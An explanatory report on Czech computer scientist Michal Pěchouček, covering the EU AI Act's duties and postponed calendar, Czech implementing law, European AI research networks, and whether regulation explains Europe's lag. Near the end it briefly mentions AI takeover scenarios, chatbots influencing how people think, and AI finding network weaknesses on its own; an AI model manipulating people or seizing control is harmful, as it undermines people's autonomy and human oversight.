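# Michal Pěchouček on European AI regulation, competitiveness and the EU AI Act

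## Who Michal Pěchouček is and what the EU AI Act requires

Michal Pěchouček is a Czech computer scientist who has been rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) since February 2026. He has worked in artificial intelligence and computer security, both at the university and in companies. In the Czech press he has commented on European AI rules, why Europe trails the United States and China, and what Europe should build for itself. The main European law on AI is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for companies and public bodies according to the risk of a given use of AI. It has applied in stages since February 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed its most demanding part.

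### Career and interests

Pěchouček co-founded CTU's AI Center in 2001 and later also headed the university's Department of Computer Science. CTU AI Center's profile *Michal Pěchouček* credits him with more than 400 publications and with research projects for NASA and the US Department of Defense, among other funders. It also mentions prg.ai, the association he started to make Prague a European centre of AI. He also co-founded companies, including the security firm Cognitive Security, which the American network equipment maker Cisco bought in 2013, and Blindspot Solutions (also called Blindspot AI), which develops AI for industry and was bought by Adastra Group in 2017. Avast, the Czech antivirus company, made him chief technology officer from 1 September 2019. According to Czech Technical University's *Avast appoints CTU professor Michal Pěchouček as Chief Technology Officer* (2019), he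 kept his professorship and continued to run the AI Center, and Avast paid for a joint laboratory at the university. The American company NortonLifeLock later took over Avast, and Pěchouček held the same post at the successor company, Gen, until 2024. In an interview with the magazine E15, republished in English by Czech Technical University (2026), he said he had gradually come to see working with people as a surer route to a resilient society than relying on technology.

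Pěchouček knows AI research and the security business from experience, and he has seen two Czech security firms come under American ownership. He did not make his name in the economics of regulation. He has also had financial and professional interests at stake. CXOTalk's *Michal Pechoucek Biography*, which dates from his years at Gen, lists him as a venture partner at Evolution Equity Partners, a fund specialising in cybersecurity, as a board member of several AI start-ups and as an early investor in Czech AI. Some of these roles may have lapsed since. Start-ups and their investors generally gain from lighter rules, and security firms and technical universities gain when governments spend on home-grown technology. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, but they are useful context for them.

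### What the Act covers

The Act imposes no duties on most AI systems in Europe, typically ones like spam filters. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put the share at 85 per cent, according to the European Commission's published answers to companies' questions. The Commission's overview sorts the remaining uses by risk.

The EU AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. An employer may not use AI to detect what its staff are feeling, except for medical or safety reasons.

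High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet a long list of requirements before selling them. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and border control, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I). Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is a standard example of the first kind. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) will have to assess and reduce the risks, train the software on data good enough to limit discrimination, log its activity, write technical documentation and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer who uses it (the "deployer") has to carry out that oversight, and both must report serious incidents.

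Transparency duties are much lighter. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must label it. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a form that software can detect. Dolejš (2026) reports in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze* that, under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent that books or orders things must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, and that an advertising picture made with AI can count as a deepfake.

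The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Their developers must publish a summary of the training material, respect copyright and keep technical documentation. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and can demand documents, test the models itself and order corrections.

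artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the ceiling is €15 million or 3 per cent. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to that lower ceiling, and European Commission's *Article 101* allows this even if a developer's only offence is intentionally or negligently refusing access to a model for testing. At both levels, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage sets the ceiling for large technology groups.

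For small and medium-sized firms, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. A start-up with €2 million in turnover that broke a transparency duty would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000, far below the €15 million that headlines tend to mention. Small firms also have to pay for documentation and testing, whether or not they are ever inspected.

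### The calendar after the postponement

European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stand since the July 2026 amendment.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their supervisors |
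| 2 August 2026 | General application, including transparency duties; enforcement begins, with Commission powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
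| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, by at most 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and fixed the start dates at the maximum delays. In its statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Council presents this as a gain in legal certainty. Parliament approved the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July,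 six days before the original deadline.

The official reason for the delay is that preparations ran late. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the standards that would show companies how to comply came late, as did the national authorities and testing bodies, which left firms with a compliance burden "heavier than expected". According to the same passage, the level of protection stays the same, so the postponement is weak evidence that the high-risk requirements are themselves excessive.

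The same amendment did lighten some duties. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it, firms somewhat above the small-business threshold can also use simplified paperwork, and an AI component that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component. But the amendment also added the new ban, which covers apps built for "nudification". It covers general image generators only if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it.

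As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, which are the heaviest part of the Act, do not yet bind anyone. Any harm the Act has done to Europe's competitiveness so far must therefore have come from the bans, the transparency duties, the rules for models, or what companies have spent or declined to build in anticipation of the high-risk rules.

### The Czech part in the delay

According to a briefing from i-star.cz, Czechia proposed during the original negotiations on the AI Act to postpone selected duties by two years, until companies had enough guidance, but the other member states refused. On 6 June 2025 Jan Kavalírek, then the government's commissioner for AI, presented a new proposal for a delay to the Council of the EU, and other countries gradually came to support it. In *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, Sedlák credits the delay largely to Czechia.

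That probably overstates it. Sedlák relies mostly on the account of Kavalírek, who calls the delay a victory for European competitiveness. Kavalírek now works for industry, including the Czech transmission company České Radiokomunikace, for which he is pursuing an AI gigafactory. The Czech proposal came five months before the Commission's, which is consistent with a real Czech contribution. But the standards were late for everyone, and the Commission would have faced the same problem in August 2026 without prompting from Prague.

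### The Czech implementing bill

As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in Czechia. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ), explains that Czechia still needs a national law to settle who supervises the Act and how penalties work. Czechia is late with that law. Member states had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but by then the Czech government had approved only a plan, dated 28 May 2025 and summarised in ÚNMZ's *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025). Petr Fiala's cabinet started work on the law. Andrej Babiš's government took it over, adjusted the text to the Omnibus and approved the bill on 9 November 2026. On the same day it set up a Government Council for AI, whose members include Pěchouček.

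Under the bill, the Telecommunication Office would become the main supervisor and the contact point for Brussels. The Czech National Bank would supervise banks and insurers, and the Office for Personal Data Protection would also have a supervisory role. Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) puts the cost at more than 207 million crowns (roughly €8 million) for 2026 to 2028, with at least 24 posts at the Telecommunication Office alone. Two disputes were still open when the bill reached the cabinet. The data protection office questions its own role and expects to receive too little money for it, and the national cybersecurity agency wants to give opinions only on matters under its own legislation.

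Companies will probably notice two provisions most. First, the supervisor will be able to ask a firm to correct a breach, and if the firm does so, no penalty proceedings will follow, according to a 9 November statement by the Ministry of Industry and Trade, posting as Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026). Nothing in the ministry's summary requires the supervisor to start with such a warning. The second provision is a regulatory sandbox, where a company can test a new AI product with an authority's supervision and advice before selling it. The Czech standardisation agency would run the sandbox, which does not exist yet. On 1 December Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026) still listed its preparation among the topics of the ministry's AI committee, though the Omnibus has given member states until August 2027 to open one. The bill caps fines for public bodies at 10 million crowns.

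The bill goes next to the Chamber of Deputies, Brejlová notes in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*. The Telecommunication Office has already had a department for AI supervision since September, under Anna Hroudová, who used to manage digital policy at the Czech Confederation of Industry. The ministry wants the law to take effect on the fifteenth day after publication because it fears that the Commission will open infringement proceedings against Czechia. Louda (2026) stresses in *Ode dneška vstupují v platnost nové regulace umělé inteligence* that the duties already in force bind Czech firms whether or not parliament has acted. The Czech office that is meant to enforce most of these duties is still waiting for its powers.

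Pěchouček's views on these issues come mostly from interviews in the Czech press, several of them available only as summaries or rough translations on the Czech Technical University's website. The English text of the E15 interview there runs separate passages together in mid-sentence, so wording quoted from it may be the translator's as much as his.

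## Up to 2025: European research networks and his early statements

By 2026 European AI researchers had been debating for eight years why Europe was behind and what to do about it. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) began with an open letter on 24 April 2018, in which leading machine learning researchers warned that Europe was "not keeping up". They wrote that many of the best laboratories and doctoral places were in North America, and that investment there and in China was much larger. They founded an association that December. According to ELLIS's *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (2018), the association was to link laboratories, run a doctoral programme across Europe and give industry a single point of contact.

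CAIRNE, originally called CLAIRE, started in June 2018. ELLIS concentrated on machine learning, while CAIRNE wanted to support every branch of AI, including automated reasoning, which engineers use to prove that hardware and software are free of certain errors. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek called for a confederation of laboratories. According to a short summary from CLAIRE, existing laboratories would stay where they were and work on joint projects, and some would become regional centres of excellence. A new central hub would supply what no single laboratory could afford, above all a "Google-scale" computing centre. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff. Researchers would visit for a while and then return to their own laboratories, so that those laboratories did not lose them to the hub.

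The model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states jointly fund. CAIRNE expected to need about ten times the budget of a FET Flagship, then the EU's largest type of research project, for at least ten years. The EU, national governments and industry would share the cost.

The founders' reasons for this are relevant to the later argument about regulation. Leiden University's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019) cites a European Commission figure that private investment in AI was seven times higher in the United States than in Europe in 2017. It attributes the loss of European talent to lower pay, too few ambitious projects, poor research infrastructure, bureaucracy and a lack of critical mass. CLAIRE's *FAQ* adds the risk of depending on AI developed elsewhere, which might not fit European values well. AI regulation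 is not among the causes listed, though the EU had not yet written any.

In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI, which combined plans for research with a first outline of rules for high-risk uses. CAIRNE welcomed it, claiming in CIIRC CTU's *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research* (2020) that the Commission had adopted "all key parts" of its own vision for excellence. CAIRNE grew from 250 research groups and institutes in March 2019 to more than 370 in 35 countries. CIIRC CTU currently lists eight CAIRNE offices and nine advisory groups, but no shared facility to serve as the hub.

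Czech researchers set up their own platform, AICZECHIA, on 16 January 2019. By the platform's count, reported by Czech Technical University (2019), Czech academic AI research involved almost 900 people, and its operating costs for 2018 were more than 900 million crowns (about €35 million). AICZECHIA's members said their aims were fully in line with those of CAIRNE and ELLIS, and they hoped Czechia would become one of the pillars of a future European centre of excellence. They argued that this required a united Czech position abroad and government support.

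### Which networks Pěchouček belonged to

Pěchouček was a member of AICZECHIA. CIIRC CTU's *Potřebujeme, aby Česko vystupovalo v oblasti umělé inteligence jednotně, říká AICZECHIA* (2019) lists him as one of eight CTU scientists among the platform's 42 representatives. Vladimír Mařík of CIIRC, CTU's institute for informatics, robotics and cybernetics, was its temporary head and proposed Jan Černocký from Brno as his successor.

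There is no sign that he held a post in CAIRNE or spoke for it. Its Prague office opened in February 2019 at CIIRC, which is separate from the faculty where Pěchouček ran the AI Center. According to CLAIRE, Josef Urban initiated the office and Anna Tahovská heads it. CLAIRE's list of Czech research members includes groups from CIIRC, Charles University, Brno and the Academy of Sciences, but not Pěchouček's centre.

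Pěchouček's link to ELLIS is also institutional rather than personal. CIIRC became ELLIS's Prague unit at the end of 2019, with Josef Šivic as director, and Pěchouček is not among the six fellows CIIRC CTU names. In May 2026 ELLIS admitted a national unit, in which CTU takes part alongside CIIRC and four other institutions. ELLIS's *Unit Czechia* lists cybersecurity and game theory among the unit's strengths, and the AI Center has long worked on both.

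His own European ties were older and more specialised. His *Curriculum vitae* (Pěchouček, 2025) lists past seats on the boards of AgentLink, a European research network, and EURAMAS, the European association for multi-agent systems, which he helped to found. Multi-agent systems are groups of programs or robots that pursue their own goals while cooperating or competing. The CV does not mention CAIRNE or ELLIS, but it lists him as co-founder and chair of the executive committee of prg.ai, where he put his effort.

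### prg.ai and the Prague "superhub"

CTU, Charles University, the Academy of Sciences and the City of Prague launched prg.ai on 16 May 2019. In Charles University's press release, *Praha chce přitáhnout experty na umělou inteligenci* (2019), Pěchouček said the main aim was to attract "the best brains from abroad" and raise interest in working in Prague. He also wanted the city to become known worldwide as a cosmopolitan, technological place to live. He added that developing artificial intelligence requires human intelligence above all.

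He took the idea from North America and Britain, where AI centres had been drawing scientists from around the world for some time. Uhlíková (2019), in *Praha chce přitáhnout experty na umělou inteligenci*, quotes him calling Prague "a good brand" that could become a world-famous AI ecosystem. Both prg.ai and CAIRNE started from the same worry about talent, but CAIRNE wanted governments to pay for one large shared facility, while Pěchouček wanted to make a single city attractive enough that researchers, founders and investors would choose it themselves.

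The "superhub" was to have three parts: industry, start-ups and academia. Pěchouček opened the launch and set out targets for the next five years, which the Prague company GoodAI recorded in GoodAI's *Launch of prg.ai* (2019):

- 5,000 AI jobs in Prague
- at least 500 new AI graduates a year in Czechia
- 50 new AI start-ups a year
- 50 million a year in investment (GoodAI gives no currency)

Prague already ranked sixth in Europe for AI jobs per head, just behind Paris and Berlin, and its universities produced more than a hundred AI graduates a year. The government also listened to the founders. The 2019 national AI strategy, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice*, opens with thanks to prg.ai (as "Prague.ai") and AICZECHIA, among others, for helping to draft it.

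By its third anniversary, prg.ai had prg.ai Minor, a joint study programme with four faculties of two universities. More than 300 students had applied and over 100 had been admitted. With partners, the association had brought the free online course *Elements of AI* to Czechia. Its database of the Prague scene listed 114 start-ups and companies, 52 research groups and 17 venture capital funds and accelerators, according to *New director of prg.ai sets off to shape Prague* (Caltová, 2022). Pěchouček said there that prg.ai had become "the heart of the Prague AI scene".

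The association later helped launch a national platform, announced in *prg.ai newsletter #44*. By November 2025, the map of Czech AI had nearly 500 entries, and that autumn's AI festival, Dny AI, reached 36 cities. *prg.ai newsletter #55* also cites an estimate by the Prague Innovation Institute that the city's technology companies were worth €19 billion, eight times their 2019 value. Prague came third in central and eastern Europe, after Tallinn and Kyiv, though it had fewer unicorns (private companies worth over a billion dollars) than other hubs.

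These numbers don't show whether prg.ai met its targets. Fifty start-ups a year would have meant 250 new ones by 2024, but the 114 firms in the 2022 database were the total listed at the time rather than the number founded in a year. The 500 entries cover the whole country and include research groups and non-profits. The €19 billion covers all technology, and much of that growth would surely have happened without the association. prg.ai can fairly take credit for smaller achievements, including a study programme, a well-connected community and a public profile for Czech AI.

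Prg.ai also brought together people with a commercial stake in the field. Avast backed its launch less than four months before Pěchouček joined the company's management. The people named on the association's *About us* page include representatives of Avast, of his former company Blindspot Solutions and of Resistant AI, in which he has invested since 2019. That is normal for a group meant to connect universities with business, but it gave prg.ai an interest in how strictly AI companies are regulated.

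### His record on EU rules before 2026

At the launch of prg.ai, Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, raised the subject of regulation. She advised that, to succeed, the Czechs should attract talent, invest, and avoid over-regulating AI while holding it to data protection and privacy law. Pěchouček's remarks, as reported by GoodAI, were about jobs, graduates, start-ups and investment, not regulation.

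No direct comment by Pěchouček on the AI Act from before 2026 has been found, whether on the white paper, the April 2021 draft or the law's adoption in 2024.

On 29 October 2020 the Czech edition of Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, published *ČR chce být špičkou v umělé inteligenci a je proti regulaci* (Hendrych, 2020), on Czech opposition to strict European rules. The government of the time favoured self-regulation, with "red lines" for risky uses such as facial recognition and social scoring. The English version, *Czechia wants to be AI leader and rejects regulation*, quotes a CTU scientist and a co-founder of prg.ai, who disagree with each other. Neither is Pěchouček, though a reader could easily think otherwise.

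The CTU scientist, Tomáš Mikolov, had worked at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. He regarded most AI as statistics applied to large datasets and doubted that it made sense to regulate the use of statistics at European level. He would rather have discussed support for research, so that Europe did not fall behind. The co-founder, Pavel Juruš, said he favoured caution. He thought it a mistake to equate regulation with obstacles to business, and expected a well-designed framework to help commercial uses of AI. He thought Czechia lacked government money and a strategy for research. Because these colleagues disagreed so widely, Pěchouček's position cannot be inferred from theirs.

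His interviews from the Avast years are mostly about security. During the pandemic he told Scammell, of the technology site Verdict, that attackers as well as defenders were adopting AI, and that industry had to work with universities to keep up with cybercrime. He had brought four AI scientists from CTU with him to Avast. Asked to separate hype from real disruption, he said "AI is not hype". The interview does not cover EU regulation.

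In May 2024, the month the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval, Pěchouček appeared on the Czech podcast *Crunch*, where he discussed the rapid development of AI and its effects on areas including education (University of West Bohemia, 2024). At Planet AI, a Prague conference in autumn 2025, he talked about how fast AI was changing the labour market, and a speaker from the consultancy PwC gave the session on the AI Act.

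The lack of quotations from him about the Act is weak evidence of what he thought of it. The technology chief of a listed company has good reasons to be careful in public, so he may have had firm views and kept them for private meetings. But the record does show that he chose to campaign for people, companies and research in these years.

### The 2025 campaign for rector

CTU's Academic Senate dismissed the rector, Vojtěch Petráček, in May 2025. Pěchouček, who had stood unsuccessfully in 2017, ran for rector against a vice-rector, Radek Holý, and the dean of his faculty, Petr Páta. On 22 October he won in the first round with 28 votes.

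During the campaign he answered written questions from staff and students. One of his aims was to take CTU from 189th place in the QS world ranking for engineering and technology into the top hundred within ten years, which would put it about level with the Technical University of Dresden. In his *Odpovědi Michal Pěchoučka na otázky z akademické obce*, he explained what he thought CTU was missing.

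The first gap was that CTU had too few prestigious EU projects, such as grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists purely on the quality of their proposals. He pointed to Charles University, which had won eight ERC grants the previous year and had for years run a programme to help young researchers start their own groups. His version, ČVUT Starting, would create up to ten assistant professor posts a year, paid for from the education ministry's funding for long-term research.

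He also called weak links with the best European universities a major failing. CTU already belonged to EuroTeQ, an alliance of technical universities that also includes Israel's Technion, and he wanted to base a partnership strategy on that experience. He proposed visiting professors from leading European institutions and doctoral students with two supervisors, the second from a university "demonstrably better than CTU". This condition suggests that he saw alliances as a way to raise CTU's standards.

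He said CTU had to increase its work with companies "dramatically" and that he would look for firms to sponsor professorships. Asked how to judge applied research, he ranked income from licences first, with research paid for by companies close behind. He saw public grants for applied research mainly as a way to produce results that someone might license. This commercial standard favours fields with customers nearby, as he acknowledged in the case of Dresden, whose university benefits from the semiconductor and chemical industries around it.

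When two people asked about CTU's dependence on Microsoft, Pěchouček replied that it was not fundamentally different from that of other universities, public bodies or corporations. He wanted secure and reliable services at a good price, with as little "vendor lock-in" as possible and no risky dependence on any one group of suppliers. He treated this as a matter of good purchasing and did not mention European alternatives.

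After the election, he said in *Pražská technika* (2025), the magazine of the Czech Technical University (CTU), that eight years earlier he had wanted CTU to be "the MIT of Central Europe". Now it mattered much more to him that CTU join the "family of top European technical universities" and work closely with the best in Europe, to help CTU compete internationally and Czech industry succeed. He thought CTU's potential for large industrial partnerships was comparable to that of the Technical University of Munich or ETH Zurich. To fulfil that potential, its researchers would have to spend more time learning what companies needed and then propose medium- or long-term projects. He suggested guaranteeing that academics who would rather start a company could return to their old posts if it failed.

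## Spring 2026: is regulation the reason Europe trails the United States and China?

In early May 2026, three months after Pěchouček became rector, the Czech business magazine Hrot interviewed him about the hopes and threats of AI. Goldbergerová (2026) compares AI to a train on its way to Europe with the United States and China already on board. She adds that excessive regulation, which people often mention, is not the main reason Europe trails them. According to the headline, AI is not a nuclear bomb and the race will not have a single winner.

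The sentence about regulation is the magazine's paraphrase, so Pěchouček may have put it more cautiously. The interview covered what is holding back innovation in the EU, but the summary on CTU's website doesn't include his answer.

He came closer to naming a cause in an interview with Vogue, which CTU (2026) republished in English the same month. The interviewer suggested that Americans had wider opportunities thanks to their free capital market. Pěchouček agreed as far as start-ups were concerned, but attributed this to Europe's divided market, saying that the United States is unified while the EU is "not even that integrated". He was talking about technology start-ups in general rather than AI. In science, he considers Europe a superpower. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, attracts applicants from Canada, Japan and Israel, while the United States is spending less on science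 than it did.

He also told Vogue that he was "a big supporter of AI security and AI safety and AI regulation", though he did not mention the EU AI Act. This is his clearest statement on regulation so far, and it makes Hrot's paraphrase more believable, since someone who blamed rules for Europe's position would probably not describe himself this way. He made an exception for universities. In other fields he would measure twice and cut once, he said, but universities are already so conservative that they should be brave and try everything.

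### What "no single winner" means for a latecomer

The opposite view is that whoever reaches advanced AI first takes everything. AI that is good enough at AI research helps its owner build a better system sooner, and that system speeds up work on the next one. The leader's advantage therefore grows with every round, whereas in most industries rivals copy the leader and catch up. Eventually nobody can close the gap in business, or perhaps in war, hence the comparison with the nuclear bomb. If this is right, Europe has to accept almost any sacrifice to catch up, and a law that delayed a European developer by six months might decide the outcome.

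If there is no single winner, a late start is a serious disadvantage, but Europe can still succeed. It can buy or adapt models from elsewhere and earn money by using them well. Compliance is then an ordinary cost to weigh against the harm the rules prevent. These steps follow from the claim in Hrot's headline, though Pěchouček is not on record as stating them.

According to DW's *AI* (2026), Europeans may find it hard or even impossible to catch up in large language models. Philippe Aghion, a French economist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on innovation and growth, recommends that they bring AI to fields where they are already strong. His example is health, where he thinks European data are "much better than in the US". Thomas Saueressig of SAP, Europe's biggest software company, makes a similar case for manufacturing.

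But Europe can still lose in a market with "no single winner". In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) draws on a 2024 report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, to describe AI as a winner-takes-most game. Cloud computing already looks like this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2 per cent. AI models may be going the same way, since 73 per cent of foundation models (large general models that others build on) since 2017 have come from the United States and 15 per cent from China.

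People who think AI is starting to speed up its own development could also challenge the claim. The title of Respekt's September 2026 podcast with four Czech experts, *AI začíná tvořit samu sebe*, translates as "AI is starting to create itself" and is followed by a warning that humanity may be the loser in the race between the United States and China. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the first step of the winner-takes-all argument holds, and anyone who expects several winners has to explain how the others keep up with the leader.

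### The case against the rules

Csernatoni reads Draghi as blaming Europe's weak competitiveness largely on "inconsistent, restrictive regulation". Restrictive rules can be loosened, but the remedy for rules that differ between countries is often more European law. For example, Marlene Schörner of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin told DW that investors want to know whether they can recover their money if a company goes bankrupt, and that the answer varies a lot between member states. The text of the AI Act is the same in every member state, though each has its own supervisors.

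Draghi's second complaint overlaps with what Pěchouček told Vogue about integration. So one can agree with Hrot that *excessive* regulation is not the main problem and still think that differences between national laws are a large part of the problem.

Czech critics have mostly made the first complaint. In *The EU's new AI law comes into force* (Smith, 2025), the AI expert Jan Romportl says Europe lacks its own foundation models, social networks and distribution channels, and that "another regulation will only worsen the situation". Zdeněk Valut, director of YDEAL Group, fears that companies like Meta might one day leave and Chinese firms would replace them. Patrik Tovaryš, who works for Meta, says regulation has often hindered innovation in Europe. Petra Stupková of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence defends the Act as protection against Chinese-style social scoring, but concedes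 some restrictions may need adjusting for research.

The Act regulates Tovaryš's employer. Romportl has a better argument, but he says Europe was already behind for other reasons and the Act makes things worse, which is compatible with Hrot's sentence. The article also wrongly lists automated CV screening as banned, when the Act classifies it as high-risk.

Mistakes like this bothered the Czech AI specialist Jan Tyl. According to Tyl on alphai.cz (2024), Tomáš Mikolov, the CTU scientist who had doubted the case for EU rules in 2020, claimed that people who know nothing about the technology are writing the regulation. Tyl replied that many of the Act's critics know nothing about the regulation and probably haven't read its key passages. Mikolov also thinks Europe and Czechia are "tragically lagging behind" and that AI is not a threat, according to a podcast host's summary reprinted by CIIRC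 CTU. If Mikolov is right about the people drafting the law, there is good reason to expect bad rules, but that doesn't show how much those rules have held Europe back.

Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, thinks the Act took effect too early and that the EU is amending it before it has properly applied, according to e15's summary of his view in *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák*. The postponement of the high-risk rules supports this view. But Polčák also sees an advantage in acting at European level. He says nobody would talk to the Czechs if these were only Czech rules, and he expects the large technology companies to adapt, with a fair number of exceptions.

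By November 2026, Czech politicians and innovation managers were still citing several causes together. e15 reported on a debate between Ondřej Krutílek, a Czech member of the European Parliament, and Pavel Jovanovič, head of the Central Bohemian Innovation Centre. Its summary lists a shortage of capital, the difficulty of turning research into products, and European regulation as obstacles, without ranking them.

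Csernatoni thinks other causes matter far more, but concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off entrepreneurs and investors "before ideas even reach the drawing board". This concession may help the critics more than any of these complaints. The reputation could deter people before the high-risk duties apply, but the effect is very hard to measure because companies that were never founded don't appear in the statistics.

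### Capital and computing power

Europe trailed the United States in AI investment before the EU began to regulate AI, which is rough evidence that regulation did not create the gap. The sevenfold American lead in private AI investment that CAIRNE's supporters cited dates from 2017. In 2023 AI companies in the United States raised $68 billion of venture capital, eight and a half times the $8 billion raised in the EU. Technický týdeník, reporting on a Prague conference in spring 2026, puts the American share of global AI capital at 77 per cent and the European share at 11 per cent, again a ratio of seven to one.

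These figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but the ratio has hardly changed, and the first figure predates any draft of the AI Act. The Act therefore can't have created the gap, though it may have helped it persist. The comparison is much less informative about regulation as a whole, since many of the national laws that divide the European market predate 2017.

A speaker at the same conference said that Europe has about as many AI start-ups as the United States. If strict rules were deterring many founders, Europe would probably have fewer. The count doesn't include companies that emigrated or never grew, but it suggests that European founders get started and then struggle to raise enough money.

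Regulation probably does deter some investment at the margin, because investors avoid places where they expect compliance to reduce their returns. But much of Europe's money is not invested in technology at all. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, has pointed out that Europeans hold about €12 trillion in household savings, most of which goes into property and government bonds. European banks are often reluctant to lend to start-ups, which tend to fail and have no collateral. Aghion recommends venture capital, more pension funds, longer-term financing of research and a Franco-German version of DARPA, the American military research agency that played an important role in developing the internet and GPS. He sees regulation as a possible selling point, since people want protection and may prefer "a more ethical AI".

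The gap is widest in computing power. On 30 July 2026 e15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory* reported that the Commission had opened a competition to build up to seven AI gigafactories. These are very large computing centres that the EU and member states will help to fund. České Radiokomunikace is bidding with a site at Zbraslav in Prague. The table compares this programme with European AI investment and the plans of four American companies.

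| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in Europe, 2025 (Technický týdeník) | $21.8 billion, a record and up 58% on 2024 | Money invested in AI in Europe, apparently mostly venture capital |
| EU gigafactories (e15) | Up to €10 billion of public money, meant to attract at least €20 billion of private money (about $34 billion together) | The whole programme for up to seven sites, not a yearly budget |
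| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 (DW, citing Bloomberg) | $650 billion | Planned spending on data centres in a single year |

The four companies planned to spend about thirty times as much in 2026 as investors put into European AI in 2025. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the entire gigafactory budget, including its private share, in about nineteen days. By October, their planned capital spending of all kinds had risen to as much as $740 billion, according to figures published by Fortune.

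The comparison exaggerates Europe's weakness in two ways. Venture capital funds young companies, whereas most of the American money buys buildings and chips for very large ones, so the seven-to-one ratio is a fairer guide to how start-ups are doing. The American companies also build data centres around the world, including in Europe. Even so, lighter rules alone seem unlikely to close a gap this large, because a European company that saved every euro it spends on complying with the AI Act would still have far less computing power than its American rivals.

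Csernatoni similarly argues that a fragmented market, too little venture capital willing to take risks and dependence on foreign cloud companies hold Europe back "far more than regulations do". She is less convincing when she attributes American as well as Chinese dominance partly to aggressive state-backed investment, because the $650 billion comes from four private companies.

On this evidence, Hrot's sentence is probably right about the AI Act. It is less certain for European law in general, and Pěchouček treats the lack of integration as a real handicap. He is not pessimistic about the outcome, though. The headline of *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců* (Mareš, 2026), a piece about his plans for start-ups at CTU, quotes him: "I believe in Europe".

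### The dangers he worries about

Pěchouček told Hrot that he was not afraid of the science-fiction scenario in which AI takes over the world. He thinks the biggest danger is that "a person gradually loses his ability to make decisions for himself". Goldbergerová also mentions change too fast for society to adapt to. A few days later, TV Noe (2026) introduced an interview with him by describing how AI already chooses the news people see and the friends social networks suggest.

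He has also mentioned, without ranking them, a brutal transformation of the labour market, more sophisticated cyber fraud and chatbots' ability to influence how people think (E15, 2026). In an interview for E15's programme FLOW, summarised by CTU (2026), he said he expects the middle class to suffer most, including programmers, lawyers and banking analysts. He also warned about cyberattacks by regimes such as North Korea, because attacking is cheap and defence keeps getting more expensive. He said AI systems such as Anthropic's Mythos can already find weaknesses in any network on their own.

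He doubts that anything will stop AI. He told E15 that around 2010 he used to say AI would not "eat us alive" because people could do that themselves, and that new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators would come first. He said that all of these have since arrived, and that without them progress in AI would be unstoppable.

His remedies for the loss of autonomy are mostly educational. "We must teach people to resist algorithmic manipulation," he said on FLOW, where he recommended mathematics and reading. He wants Czechia to train more psychologists, so that fewer people use AI as a substitute for therapy. But he has also sought state restrictions, signing a petition in spring 2026 that called on the government to limit smartphones in schools across the board.

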